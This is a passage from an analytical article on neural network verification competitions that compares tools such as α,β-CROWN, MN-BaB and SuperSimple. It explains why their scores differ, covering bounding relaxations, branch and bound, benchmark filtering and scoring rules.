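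| TLL Verify Bench | two-level lattice networks | 11 + 21 | 11 + 21 | 94.8% | 91.9% |
| Reach Prob Density | probability densities | 22 + 12 | 22 + 14 | 89.5% | 98.8% |
| MNIST FC | digits, fully connected | 53 + 18 | 66 + 18 | 83.5% | 100.0% |
| Large ResNets | photographs, residual | 60 + 3 | 69 + 0 | 82.9% | 100.0% |
| Oval21 | photographs, convolutional | 19 + 1 | 25 + 1 | 70.4% | 100.0% |
| NN4Sys | database components | 106 + 0 | 152 + 0 | 63.4% | 100.0% |
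| Cifar Bias Field | photographs, uneven brightness | 36 + 1 | 69 + 1 | 54.9% | 100.0% |
| Carvana UNet | finding cars in photographs | 19 + 0 | 39 + 0 | 44.7% | 100.0% |
| VGGNet16 | large photographs | 5 + 1 | 14 + 1 | 39.2% | 100.0% |

MN-BaB beat α,β-CROWN on two benchmarks, one because it was faster and the other because α,β-CROWN was penalized. On TLL Verify Bench, both settled all 32 instances that any tool settled, but MN-BaB was the fastest tool more often than α,β-CROWN. On Collins RUL CNN, α,β-CROWN lost 100 points for reporting a real violation that its program had not saved to disk. If that answer had earned 10 points instead, α,β-CROWN would have scored at least 722 points to MN-BaB's 715.

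MN-BaB's attack did better than α,β-CROWN's on the Large ResNets benchmark, which the α,β-CROWN team had built from images that survived a 100-step PGD attack with 20 random restarts. MN-BaB found violations on three of these images in less than two seconds each. VeriNet found violations on the same three, while α,β-CROWN found none.

The move from ERAN to MN-BaB helped on Oval21, where ERAN had proved 6 of 30 properties in 2021 and MN-BaB proved 19 of 30 on a new sample in 2022. MN-BaB did worse than ERAN on ACAS Xu, proving 110 properties where ERAN had proved 125 of the same set a year earlier with the same time limit. The organisers ran ACAS Xu without scoring in 2022, so the team may have spent little effort on it.

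### SRI ResNet A and B

The MN-BaB team proposed SRI ResNet A and B to show how training affects verification. Earlier benchmarks had also varied network layout, which made it impossible to isolate the effect of training. Both networks have three residual blocks, eight ReLU layers and about 11,000 neurons, much like ResNet8-A in the paper. The team trained A against a weaker attack than B.

Each network has 72 instances with a five-minute limit. For each image, the team searched for the smallest change that let an attack succeed, up to 0.005, and set ε to 0.7 times that value. An attack should therefore fail on every instance, but the tools found violations in 12 instances on A and 11 on B, so the team's search apparently missed some adversarial images.

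MN-BaB settled 30 instances on A and 38 on B, while α,β-CROWN settled 32 and 39. MN-BaB made up most of the difference through speed bonuses, since it was fastest on 19 instances on A and 24 on B, compared with 7 and 9 for α,β-CROWN. Both tools scored 435 points on B. The stronger training of B helped both verifiers, but each left at least 33 of B's 72 instances unsolved.

These results are less favourable to MN-BaB than those in its paper, where it verified 23 images on ResNet8-A and β-CROWN verified 18. In the competition, α,β-CROWN's developers set up their tool themselves, used a newer version, and knew the benchmark in advance.

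MN-BaB would still have finished second without its own two benchmarks, scoring 821 points to VeriNet's 749.

### Where the winner's lead came from

α,β-CROWN finished 257 points ahead. Coverage in the simple sense explains none of this, because both tools entered every benchmark. It mattered more further down: MN-BaB earned 324 of its 484-point lead over nnenum on the four benchmarks that nnenum skipped. Speed bonuses explain little of the gap at the top either. If speed had earned nothing, α,β-CROWN would have scored about 1,282 and MN-BaB about 1,048, a gap of 234.

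The VGGNet16, Carvana UNet, Cifar Bias Field and NN4Sys benchmarks accounted for 198 points, about three quarters of the gap. The evidence suggests that the gap on these four benchmarks was mainly due to engineering.

VGGNet16 has 138 million parameters and more than 13 million neurons. nnenum, which ran without a GPU but with 256 GB of memory, proved 11 properties on it, more than twice as many as MN-BaB. On Cifar Bias Field, VeriNet proved 69 properties, as many as α,β-CROWN, without multi-neuron constraints or cutting planes. It often took about five seconds on instances that MN-BaB failed to settle in five minutes. A lack of tighter constraints therefore cannot explain MN-BaB's result on this benchmark, and a poor choice of mode or settings is a more likely cause.

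The Carvana UNet networks have about 300,000 neurons and label each pixel of a photograph. MN-BaB's 19 proofs took between 28 and 171 seconds each, and it found no more before the 300-second limit, so a modest increase in speed would probably not have closed the gap. α,β-CROWN took 7.5 seconds to prove one of the properties that MN-BaB missed. The gap on NN4Sys looks more like a plain difference in speed. Its networks have few inputs, and MN-BaB took at least twice as long on many of the longer instances that both tools settled. α,β-CROWN's team had also helped to propose that benchmark.

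Some of this engineering follows from MN-BaB's method, which stores multipliers for its constraints and recomputes the limits of later layers after each split. This makes large networks harder to fit on a graphics card. To save memory, MN-BaB already shares one set of parameters among all the neurons of a layer when it computes their limits.

The difference in bounding methods is clearest on Oval21, where α,β-CROWN outscored MN-BaB by 30 points. Brix and colleagues observe that the top two tools of 2022 both added constraints spanning multiple neurons to branch and bound. MN-BaB used PRIMA's constraints, and α,β-CROWN used cutting planes from a solver. They conclude that successful tools use GPUs to handle tight encodings efficiently. But α,β-CROWN's entry required CPLEX, the solver that finds its cutting planes, only for Oval21, so it evidently won the other benchmarks without them.

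Even on Oval21, the cuts may not explain the whole difference, because MN-BaB was also slow on easy instances. It took 82 seconds on the first one, compared with 15 for VeriNet and 9 for α,β-CROWN. It was similarly slow on MNIST FC, where it spent 95 seconds on a property that α,β-CROWN proved in less than one second and VeriNet in two. ETH did not enter later editions, so the competition never tested whether a faster implementation of the same method would have caught up.

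## What the scores show about complete and incomplete verification

The top three tools of 2022, α,β-CROWN, MN-BaB and VeriNet, were all complete verifiers. Müller and colleagues note that all three combined linear bound propagation on a GPU with branch and bound. The ranking is limited evidence for complete verification, because the scoring rules give an incomplete verifier no credit for stopping early and several benchmarks leave out problems that incomplete methods can solve.

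### Why a complete verifier should win

A tool scores zero whether it answers "unknown" or times out, so an incomplete verifier that stops after two seconds on an instance with a five-minute limit gains nothing from the 298 seconds it saved. A complete verifier can run the same quick method first and spend the remaining time splitting the problem. It settles every instance the quick method settles, just as fast, and may settle more by splitting. Even the speed bonuses of 2021 and 2022 did not penalise this approach.

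A program that keeps trying risks only a wrong answer, so one with no errors in its proofs has no reason to stop early. A correct answer earns 10 points, and since 2023 the penalty for a wrong one has been 150, so an extra answer is worth giving if the chance that it is wrong is below 10 ÷ (10 + 150), or 6.25%.

### SuperSimple, a verifier that never splits

The 2026 competition provides a test of this argument. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University, one of that year's organisers, entered SuperSimple, the minimal verifier that found nearly all the violations on cora. If its PGD attack fails, SuperSimple computes bounds with CROWN and then with α-CROWN, and it returns "unknown" if neither proves the property. It uses auto_LiRPA, the library α,β-CROWN is built on, so the two tools start from much the same bounds.

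Kaulen wanted to show how much a user could verify without specialist knowledge or large computers, and to find benchmarks that had become so easy that they no longer separated modern verifiers.

In the regular track, SuperSimple found 1,007 violations, compared with 1,182 for α,β-CROWN, but only 544 proofs, compared with 1,982. It scored 665.3 points, and α,β-CROWN scored 2,344.0. The table shows selected benchmarks from the results Ladner and colleagues published.

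| Benchmark | Task | SuperSimple's proofs | α,β-CROWN's proofs | SuperSimple's violations | α,β-CROWN's violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalBeWare | recognising malware | 120 | 121 | 29 | 29 |
| cora | images, fully connected | 21 | 25 | 126 | 127 |
| dist_shift | distorted digits | 53 | 64 | 8 | 8 |
| safeNLP | classifying sentences | 161 | 418 | 662 | 662 |
| ACAS Xu | aircraft collision avoidance | 54 | 139 | 38 | 47 |
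| relusplitter | rewritten older networks | 28 | 96 | 24 | 24 |
| LinearizeNN | steering an aircraft on a taxiway | 14 | 59 | 1 | 1 |
| NN4Sys | database and video systems | 26 | 194 | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR100 | photographs, residual | 0 | 127 | 33 | 33 |
| TinyImageNet | photographs, residual | 0 | 139 | 35 | 38 |

A basic attack found most of the violations, but most of the proofs needed more than a single round of computing bounds. On MalBeWare, SuperSimple scored 99.3%, the same as NeuralSAT and higher than vibecheck, which came second overall.

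The lack of splitting explains only part of the gap in the total scores. SuperSimple has no results on seven of the 24 benchmarks because it either could not handle the networks or ran out of time on every instance. α,β-CROWN earned 700 points on those seven. On the other 17 benchmarks, SuperSimple found 93% as many violations as α,β-CROWN but only 31% as many proofs.

SuperSimple also scored zero on SAT ReLU, a benchmark of logic puzzles encoded as networks. It gave 65 correct answers, but the organisers judged 14 others incorrect and deducted 2,100 points. If it had returned "unknown" in those 14 cases, it would have scored 65.0% on the benchmark and about 730 points over all 17 benchmarks, still less than half of α,β-CROWN's 1,644.

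SuperSimple also ran on different hardware, a machine with 64 virtual processors and no GPU. Comparing it with nnenum, a complete verifier that ran on the same type of machine, removes this difference. nnenum proved 139 properties on ACAS Xu and 59 on LinearizeNN, while SuperSimple proved 54 and 14. The ACAS Xu networks have five inputs and the LinearizeNN networks have four, so covering all the cases is feasible. On MalBeWare, whose networks have about 4,000 inputs, SuperSimple proved 120 properties and nnenum 79. Splitting helped a lot on small problems, but completeness alone did not make up for slower or looser bounds on larger ones.

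### Tools that only look for violations

Since a basic attack finds most violations, a tool might try to score well without proving anything. DNNF took this approach in 2021, converting each property into a robustness problem and running a PGD attack on it. The conversion lets DNNF handle properties that compare outputs with inputs, such as a requirement that the output exceed the input.

DNNF finished last of the 12 tools. Of the 55 violations it found, 41 were on ACAS Xu, and its score there implies that 28 of those were easy ones, worth one point each. Its attack was also weak on some networks. It found two violations on marabou-cifar10, where ERAN and α,β-CROWN each found 52.

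Even a much better attack would not have been enough to win. In the 2026 regular track, a tool that found every violation α,β-CROWN found but proved nothing would have scored about 733 points, less than a third of α,β-CROWN's total. It would have scored 100% on the traffic-sign benchmark, where no tool proved any property, but nothing on NN4Sys or VGGNet16, where no tool found a violation.

SobolBox, which Sarthak Das of the Indian Institute of Technology Gandhinagar entered in 2026, samples inputs spread evenly through the region, then uses optimisation to search for the highest and lowest outputs. If the extremes it finds satisfy the property, it reports that the property holds. Das describes these answers as high-confidence but unsound, because the search may have missed an output that violates the property.

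SobolBox earned points for 204 "verified" answers that it had not proved, each worth the same 10 points as a proof. These answers supplied about 224 of its 450.8 points, because the organisers can expose a false claim only when another tool finds a counterexample. A high score for "verified" answers therefore shows that a tool was usually right, but doesn't show that it proved them.

### Instances chosen to defeat simple bounds

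Several benchmarks contain few problems that an incomplete verifier could solve, because their creators removed the easy ones. For its first residual-network benchmark, in 2021, the α,β-CROWN team removed images on which a PGD attack succeeded but kept those that CROWN could prove robust. For its Large ResNets benchmark in 2022, it removed both kinds. Plain CROWN should therefore prove nothing on that benchmark, even if it does well on ordinary images.

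The team measured how well CROWN performed before any filtering. In the table, the first two percentages are shares of all test images, and the last is the share of attack-resistant images that CROWN proved robust. The 2021 figures come from Bak and colleagues and the 2022 figures from Müller and colleagues.

| Network | Year | ε | Resisted PGD | Proved by CROWN | Share of resistant images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
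| ResNet-2B | 2021 | 1/255 | 62.24% | 57.16% | 92% |
| ResNet-2B | 2021 | 2/255 | 54.82% | 26.88% | 49% |
| ResNet-4B | 2021 | 1/255 | 69.75% | 23.28% | 33% |
| ResNet-4B | 2021 | 2/255 | 61.41% | 0.24% | 0.4% |
| CIFAR100-small | 2022 | 1/255 | 37.92% | 20.14% | 53% |
| CIFAR100-medium | 2022 | 1/255 | 40.42% | 29.08% | 72% |
| CIFAR100-large | 2022 | 1/255 | 39.31% | 29.89% | 76% |
| CIFAR100-super | 2022 | 1/255 | 38.83% | 27.53% | 71% |
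| TinyImageNet-medium | 2022 | 1/255 | 21.85% | 13.51% | 62% |

The choice of ε matters as much as the choice of images. At ε = 1/255, CROWN proved robustness for nearly all the resistant images on ResNet-2B, which would have left little for a complete verifier to add. The benchmark used 2/255 for that network instead.

The 2026 results allow a rough estimate of how many of α,β-CROWN's proofs are left out by filtering. That year's CIFAR100 benchmark reused the medium and large networks and again excluded images that CROWN could prove robust. α,β-CROWN found violations on 33 of the 200 instances and proved 127 of the other 167, or 76%. Averaged over the two networks, about 39.9% of test images resist PGD, and CROWN proves 29.5% robust. If α,β-CROWN also proved 76% of the 10.4% that resist PGD but that CROWN can't prove, it would reach about 37.4% of all images. CROWN alone would then prove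 about 79% of the images that α,β-CROWN proves. The same calculation for TinyImageNet gives 65%.

SuperSimple proved nothing on either benchmark, but filtering may not be the only reason. α-CROWN is stronger than plain CROWN and should verify some images that CROWN could not. The α,β-CROWN team filtered the images on a GPU because the networks are so large, while SuperSimple had only 100 seconds per image on a CPU and may have run out of time.

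For oval21, the Oxford team set each image's ε with two searches, one for the largest ε at which an attack still failed and one for the smallest ε at which single-neuron bounds could no longer prove robustness. Calling the smaller result ε₁ and the larger ε₂, it set

ε = ε₁/3 + 2ε₂/3.

For example, if the bounds first fail at 1/255 and the attack fails up to 4/255, the instance uses 3/255, which is too large for the bounds to verify and too small for the attack to succeed. The team chose this method because a fixed ε often gives problems that either all verifiers solve or none do.

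The Relusplitter benchmark, by Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen of George Mason University, makes older instances harder by rewriting their networks so that stable neurons become unstable. The new network computes the same function, so the correct answer stays the same, but every additional unstable neuron can loosen the bounds. α,β-CROWN settled all 120 instances, while SuperSimple proved 28 of the 96 true properties.

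These choices are reasonable for comparing strong verifiers, which would all earn full points on easy problems. But they make a benchmark score a poor estimate of the share of ordinary images a verifier can handle. Dropping benchmarks that SuperSimple nearly solves, such as MalBeWare, would make the scores further understate what incomplete methods can do.

### The convex barrier

Better optimisation cannot always make an incomplete verifier succeed, because enclosing neurons one at a time limits how tight the bounds can be. The triangle relaxation is the smallest convex shape that contains a single ReLU's graph over a given input range, so no other convex enclosure of individual neurons can give a better bound for the same input ranges. Salman, Yang and colleagues call this limit a barrier in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019). For the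 small network f, the best lower bound within this limit is −0.5, although f is always 0.

One way to improve on a bound of this kind is to tighten the neurons' limits. Suppose f feeds into another neuron:

h(x) = −ReLU(−f(x) − 0.75).

Since f is always 0, the new neuron is always inactive and h is also 0. The property to prove is that h exceeds −0.1.

1. With slopes of 0 or 1, CROWN can show only that f lies between −1 and 1. The new neuron's input z = −f(x) − 0.75 then appears to lie between −1.75 and 0.25, so the neuron looks unstable.
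2. An LP solver that treats these limits as fixed bounds the neuron's output by the line 0.25(z + 1.75)/2. The triangles in the first layer give f ≥ −0.5, so z is at most −0.25, and the line allows an output of 0.1875. The lower bound on h is −0.1875, which does not prove the property.
3. α-CROWN can optimise the slopes that determine the neuron's limits. A slope of 0.5 gives f ≥ −0.5, so it shows that z is at most −0.25 before it relaxes the neuron. The neuron is therefore inactive, and the lower bound on h is exactly 0.

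Bak and colleagues report that the α,β-CROWN team gives this advantage as its reason for not using an LP solver to tighten bounds. An LP solver could match the result by solving a separate problem for each neuron's limits, but this takes much longer in a large network. Tighter limits also cannot remove the barrier, since both first-layer neurons in f already have exact limits and the bound on f is still −0.5.

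Multi-neuron constraints and branch and bound each get past the barrier and give the exact bound of 0 on f. The constraints need no splits, so an incomplete verifier can also get past the barrier, as ERAN did, but the verifier may run out of constraints to add before it finds a proof.

SafeNLP gives an unusually clear measure of the barrier in trained networks. Its networks have one hidden layer of 128 ReLUs, and the input region is a box, so a verifier can compute every neuron's limits exactly. If SuperSimple's slopes reached their best values, its 161 proofs are the most that any single-neuron relaxation could achieve. α,β-CROWN proved 418 properties and found violations of the other 662, so the relaxation was enough to prove only 39% of the true properties. Neither filtering nor hardware can explain this gap, because the benchmark's creators chose its instances at random and the networks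 are far too small for SuperSimple to need a GPU.

### What completeness means under a time limit

Before proposing the Challenging Certified Training benchmark for 2026, Kaulen measured how often a complete verifier runs out of time. He trained six image classifiers with a recent method that aims to make networks provably robust, then ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each classifier, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

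α,β-CROWN timed out on 2,994 of the 60,000 tasks, or about 5%. These timeouts alone took almost 35 days of computing time. In the table, adding the timeouts to the proofs gives the highest robust accuracy each network could have.

| Images, ε | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Proved robust | Timed out | Possible robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 66.04–72.62% |
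| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 60.28–74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 35.49–36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 34.60–35.92% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 27.81–30.17% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 28.35–32.36% |

In all three pairs, the ranges for the standard and wide networks overlap, so the tests cannot show which network is more robust. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the standard network has more proofs, but the wide one could still be more robust if most of its unsettled images are safe.

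For the competition, Kaulen drew ten instances from each network: two that α,β-CROWN had settled within 10 seconds, two that took it between 10 and 100 seconds, three that took between 100 and 1,000, and three on which it timed out. α,β-CROWN settled 38 of these 60 instances with an average time limit of six minutes. SuperSimple found 11 violations, as many as α,β-CROWN, but no proofs.

A verifier can also benefit from splitting without being complete. The ViT benchmark consists of small vision transformers, whose softmax operations cannot be divided into a finite number of linear pieces. α,β-CROWN is not guaranteed to finish on them, yet the published totals imply that it proved at least 117 of the 200 properties. SuperSimple proved at most eight. Its CPU and the benchmark's filtering both put it at a disadvantage, but α,β-CROWN's proofs show that further refinement helps even without a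 guarantee of finishing. The competition rewards verifiers that can keep improving a bound until time runs out, and completeness matters mainly because complete verifiers can usually do this.

### Fast incomplete bounds, run many times

α,β-CROWN and MN-BaB run an incomplete verification on each subproblem, so better incomplete methods directly improve complete verifiers, as optimised slopes did in the α-CROWN experiments. On a small network, β-CROWN could run more than 2,000 of these incomplete verifications per second.

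The repeated calculations add proofs but take much longer. On ResNet6-A, MN-BaB's full search proved robustness for 25 more images out of 100 than its basic bounds did, but took more than 400 times as long. The additional proofs may justify the extra time in a safety case about one network. For a developer who wants to compare hundreds of versions of a network during training, the faster method is more useful.

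Training can also reduce the need for a search. On ResNet6-B, which had stronger adversarial training, the full search verified only nine more images. The α,β-CROWN team saw a more extreme case while preparing the Large ResNets benchmark. CROWN-IBP, a training method that uses verification bounds directly, produced networks that even simple interval arithmetic could verify easily. The team considered these networks unsuitable for a competition and mixed in adversarial training, partly because pure CROWN-IBP training gave low accuracy. Müller and colleagues report that more images could also be proved robust on the mixed networks than on the pure CROWN-IBP ones, but only with a strong verifier. Relying on an incomplete verifier can therefore mean accepting a less accurate network.

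When many inputs can change, a user verifying a very large network may have time to compute one set of bounds but not the thousands that branch and bound can require. GPUPoly took more than five minutes, a typical time limit, to compute a single set on a residual network with 558,000 neurons. In 2026, α,β-CROWN settled all 18 instances on the much larger VGGNet16, which has 13 million neurons, but some of those instances allow only a single pixel to change, which can leave most neurons stable.

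## Which designs win on which kinds of benchmark

The overall ranking adds up results on very different kinds of problem. In 2021 α,β-CROWN had the top score on six of the eight scored benchmarks, while nnenum won ACAS Xu and OVAL won oval21. In 2026 α,β-CROWN had the top score, alone or tied, on 21 of the 24 benchmarks in the regular track. The table groups some of the winners by kind of problem, using results from Bak and colleagues, Müller and colleagues, and Ladner and colleagues. A dash means the comparison includes no benchmark of that kind for that year.

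| Kind of problem | 2021 | 2022 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control, few inputs | ACAS Xu: nnenum | RL benchmarks: α,β-CROWN | ACAS Xu: α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and vibecheck |
| Two-level lattice networks | – | TLL Verify Bench: FastBATLLNN | TLL Verify Bench: α,β-CROWN and four others |
| Fully connected image classifiers | mnistfc: α,β-CROWN | MNIST FC: α,β-CROWN | cora: α,β-CROWN and vibecheck |
| Convolutional image classifiers | oval21: OVAL | Oval21: α,β-CROWN | Challenging Certified Training: α,β-CROWN |
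| Residual image classifiers | cifar10-resnet: α,β-CROWN | Large ResNets: α,β-CROWN | CIFAR100: α,β-CROWN; TinyImageNet: vibecheck |
| Very large image classifiers | – | VGGNet16: α,β-CROWN | VGGNet16: α,β-CROWN |
| Sigmoids and other curved functions | eran: α,β-CROWN | – | ml4acopf: α,β-CROWN; ViT: ACT |
| Databases and other computer systems | nn4sys: α,β-CROWN | NN4Sys: α,β-CROWN | NN4Sys: α,β-CROWN |

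### Networks with few inputs

nnenum won ACAS Xu in 2021 on speed, since α,β-CROWN, VeriNet and OVAL settled just as many instances, 185 of 186. α,β-CROWN came sixth. Four of the top five tools ran on ordinary processors. The networks have only 300 neurons each, which probably leaves a GPU little to speed up.

When a network has few inputs, a verifier can split the input region into smaller boxes. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial, explains that the relaxations tighten as the boxes shrink. This happens because each neuron's input varies less within a smaller box.

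Take an unstable neuron in the first layer, whose input z is a weighted sum of the network's inputs. If z ranges from l to u, the upper line of the relaxation lies above the ReLU by at most

−lu/(u − l),

which is never more than a quarter of the range's width. Halving all five ACAS Xu inputs gives 2⁵ = 32 boxes, and in each box the range of z is half as wide. Three rounds of halving give 8⁵ = 32,768 boxes, with ranges one eighth as wide. According to the tutorial, a GPU can process tens of thousands of boxes at once.

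A small colour photograph has 3,072 inputs, so halving the range of every input once would produce 2 to the power of 3,072 boxes. Splitting one input at a time achieves little because, if all the inputs have equal weights and ranges, halving one of 3,072 narrows the range of z by about 0.016%, compared with 10% when there are only five. Splitting a ReLU removes that neuron's relaxation error completely, however many inputs the network has.

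nnenum splits ReLUs, but it also benefits from having few inputs. The 50 neurons in the first layer of an ACAS Xu network have 2⁵⁰ possible combinations of states, about 10¹⁵. Most of these cannot occur. Each neuron switches state along a flat boundary in the five-dimensional input space, and 50 such boundaries divide the space into at most

C(50,0) + C(50,1) + … + C(50,5) = 2,369,936

pieces, where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. nnenum can avoid examining most of these pieces, because it tries approximate sets before splitting. With 50 or more inputs, all 2⁵⁰ combinations can occur.

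Agate, an early-stage verifier that David Shriver entered in 2026, splits the input region and computes loose bounds with simple interval arithmetic. It proved 85 properties on ACAS Xu, where the best tools proved 139, and 162 on safeNLP, whose networks have 30 inputs and where the best tools proved 418. It proved nothing on cora or MalBeWare, whose networks have between 784 and about 4,000 inputs. But it also proved nothing on LinearizeNN, which has four inputs, so having few inputs does not always make up for loose bounds.

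By 2026 nnenum was no longer the best choice for ACAS Xu. It was still faster on some easy properties, proving one in 0.99 seconds while α,β-CROWN took 2.37. On a harder property, nnenum took 61.5 seconds and α,β-CROWN took 2.26. α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and vibecheck settled all 186 instances.

Input size and network size don't reliably predict difficulty, since some small networks are hard for most tools. The network in LSNC-ReLU, a benchmark about keeping a simulated quadrotor stable, has six inputs and 275 parameters. α,β-CROWN and vibecheck each proved 68 properties and found 12 violations, while no other tool proved any properties.

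### A tool for one kind of network

FastBATLLNN, from the University of California, Irvine, verifies only two-level lattice (TLL) networks. These compute the largest of several minimums,

f(x) = max over j of [min over i in Sⱼ of ℓᵢ(x)],

where each ℓᵢ is a linear function and each set Sⱼ selects some of those functions. An ordinary verifier receives this as a large ReLU network and has to reason about its neurons. FastBATLLNN uses the formula directly.

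Suppose the property is that f is at least c throughout the input region. The boundaries ℓᵢ(x) = c divide the region into pieces, and within each piece every ℓᵢ stays on the same side of c. The property holds in a piece if at least one set Sⱼ contains only functions that are at least c there. The largest networks in the benchmark have 64 linear functions and two inputs, so there are at most

1 + 64 + C(64,2) = 2,081

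pieces to check. For a fixed number of inputs, the running time grows polynomially with the size of the network, whereas general verification can take exponential time.

FastBATLLNN won the TLL benchmark in 2022 only because it was faster, since α,β-CROWN and MN-BaB solved as many instances. It could not enter any other benchmark, so it finished ninth overall. In 2026, α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, PyRAT and vibecheck each solved all 32 instances of the TLL benchmark. FastBATLLNN's specialized method would matter more for larger lattice networks or for applications that need many fast answers.

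### Image classifiers

On small, fully connected classifiers, α,β-CROWN could rely on a MILP solver, Gurobi. Its 2021 and 2022 entries both required Gurobi for the mnistfc benchmark, which was the only benchmark that required it in 2022. α,β-CROWN won in 2021 with ten more proofs than VeriNet, although VeriNet was fastest or tied for fastest more often.

The contest on oval21 was much closer. OVAL and α,β-CROWN each settled 14 instances in 2021, but OVAL was fastest on 11 of them and α,β-CROWN on two, so OVAL won by 164 points to 146.

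OVAL and α,β-CROWN had similar designs, so OVAL's win is evidence of a fast implementation and good choices for these networks. Both tools ran on GPUs, and OVAL's entry used β-CROWN to bound most subproblems and FSB to choose splits. For harder properties, OVAL switched to Active Set, a slower bounding method with a tighter relaxation. OVAL also led on the unscored cifar2020 benchmark because it was faster, although α,β-CROWN settled 190 instances and OVAL 187.

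Results on residual networks depended partly on whether a tool supported the architecture. In 2021, only four of the 12 teams had results on cifar10-resnet, which the α,β-CROWN team had proposed to encourage tools to support more general architectures. OVAL did not support residual connections, so it scored nothing on this benchmark.

Even a very large network can be verified on problems where few inputs change, as in the VGGNet16 instances that change a single pixel. A verifier such as nnenum can then describe the input region with a few variables. This may explain how nnenum completed its 11 proofs in 2022 without a GPU. It could read the network only because it used code from another tool to convert max-pooling layers into ReLU layers.

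In 2026, α,β-CROWN proved all 18 VGGNet16 properties, vibecheck proved 16, and PyRAT and NeuralSAT proved 15 each. nnenum entered again but settled none. The network was still too large for most tools, even though some of the input regions were simple.

No tool proved a property on the traffic-sign benchmark, so the ranking depends entirely on the search for counterexamples. α,β-CROWN found 36, vibecheck 22 and PyRAT one. A basic gradient attack gets no useful direction in which to move, because the networks use the sign function, which outputs only −1 or 1 and is flat everywhere except at zero.

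### Sigmoids and other curved functions

Half of the 72 instances in the 2021 eran benchmark involve a sigmoid network. α,β-CROWN settled 61 of the 72, so at least 25 of those it settled involved sigmoids. Brix and colleagues report that the tool used branch and bound only for ReLU networks until 2023, so its sigmoid results in 2021 must have come from good bounds, without splitting the sigmoid neurons.

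VeriNet also had relaxations designed for sigmoids. It settled 49 instances and was fastest or tied for fastest on all of them, but its speed bonuses earned it fewer points than α,β-CROWN got from its 12 extra answers. OVAL did not support sigmoids, so all 21 of its proofs on this benchmark came from the ReLU network.

The 2023 extension of branch and bound let α,β-CROWN split nonlinear functions other than ReLU. This helps on ml4acopf, a benchmark about electrical power grids whose networks contain sigmoids, squares, sines and cosines. A tool that only handles ReLUs cannot compete there, however good its bounds are. In 2026, α,β-CROWN settled 68 of the 69 instances, vibecheck 66, NeuralSAT 48 and PyRAT 40.

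ACT, from the University of New South Wales, won the ViT benchmark of vision transformers, but this is weak evidence that its design is better for transformers. ACT reported that all 200 properties held, while α,β-CROWN proved 123 and vibecheck 111. ACT gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks that year. The α,β-CROWN team, which created the ViT benchmark, had removed most instances with counterexamples and warned that the benchmark might not expose unsound verifiers.

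### Bounds, coverage and tuning

A verifier can get a high total score because it computes stronger bounds, supports more kinds of network, or uses settings chosen for each benchmark. The results are enough to partly separate these causes.

The number of benchmarks a verifier entered had a large effect on its score in 2026. Bright, a verifier from the University of Kent that supports fully connected and convolutional ReLU networks, entered 11 benchmarks and finished seventh with 1,000.5 points. PyRAT finished third with 1,813.6 points, but it scored only 995.4 on the 11 benchmarks Bright entered and earned the rest on the other 13.

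Entering more benchmarks doesn't explain why α,β-CROWN won. It scored 1,099.4 on Bright's 11 benchmarks, more than any other tool. In 2021, α,β-CROWN, VeriNet and ERAN all entered every scored benchmark. The next table averages each tool's scores over the benchmarks it entered, so skipped benchmarks don't count against it.

| Tool, 2021 | Scored benchmarks entered | Total | Average where entered |
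|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 8 | 779.7 | 97.5 |
| VeriNet | 8 | 705.0 | 88.1 |
| ERAN | 8 | 643.4 | 80.4 |
| OVAL | 7 | 581.8 | 83.1 |
| Venus2 | 3 | 189.2 | 63.1 |
| nnenum | 3 | 184.6 | 61.5 |

The average ranks OVAL above ERAN but leaves α,β-CROWN first. It still lowers a tool's score when the tool supports only part of a benchmark, as with OVAL and the sigmoid network.

The published bounding methods alone do not explain α,β-CROWN's lead, since other tools have implemented them. Bright uses both α-CROWN and β-CROWN, but it proved 89 properties on CIFAR100 while α,β-CROWN proved 127, and 278 on safeNLP while α,β-CROWN proved 418. The gap could come from cutting planes, a faster implementation, better splitting or better settings. Bright is still under development.

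Comparing α,β-CROWN with OVAL in 2021 gives some indication of how much it helps to choose methods for each benchmark. Both tools used β-CROWN, but α,β-CROWN also used Gurobi on four benchmarks, while OVAL used no external solver. On three of those four, all with ReLU networks, α,β-CROWN proved 12, 2 and 1 more properties than OVAL. The tools tied on ACAS Xu and oval21, where neither used an external solver. However, α,β-CROWN proved 14 more properties than OVAL on nn4sys without using Gurobi, so the solver was only part of its advantage.

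None of these comparisons isolates the effect of tuning, which would require running the same verifier on the same instances with its default settings and with its competition settings. NeuralSAT, whose team reports no tuning, settled 2,637 instances in the 2026 regular track, 83% as many as α,β-CROWN. A verifier can evidently do well without careful tuning, but this figure does not show how much α,β-CROWN gained from it.

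### Whether proposing a benchmark helps

Seven teams proposed benchmarks in 2021, and two of them won their own, α,β-CROWN on cifar10-resnet and OVAL on oval21. Strong tools also win on other benchmarks, so a better way to test whether tools do better on their own team's benchmark is to compare each tool's score there with its average on the other scored benchmarks it entered.

| Tool | Own benchmark | Place there | Own score | Average elsewhere |
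|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | cifar10-resnet | 1 | 100.0 | 97.1 |
| OVAL | oval21 | 1 | 100.0 | 80.3 |
| VeriNet | mnistfc | 2 | 92.7 | 87.5 |
| ERAN | eran | 3 | 70.1 | 81.9 |
| Marabou | marabou-cifar10 | 5 | 45.0 | 49.0 |
| NV.jl | nn4sys | 5 | 48.1 | 0.0 |
| NNV | verivital | 6 | 0.0 | 14.3 |

In 2021, four tools did better on their own benchmarks than on others, and three did worse. NV.jl entered only one other benchmark, where wrong answers reduced its score to zero. Excluding NV.jl, the average difference between a tool's scores on its own benchmarks and on others is less than one point. The results do not show a general advantage, though seven teams are too few to rule out a modest one.

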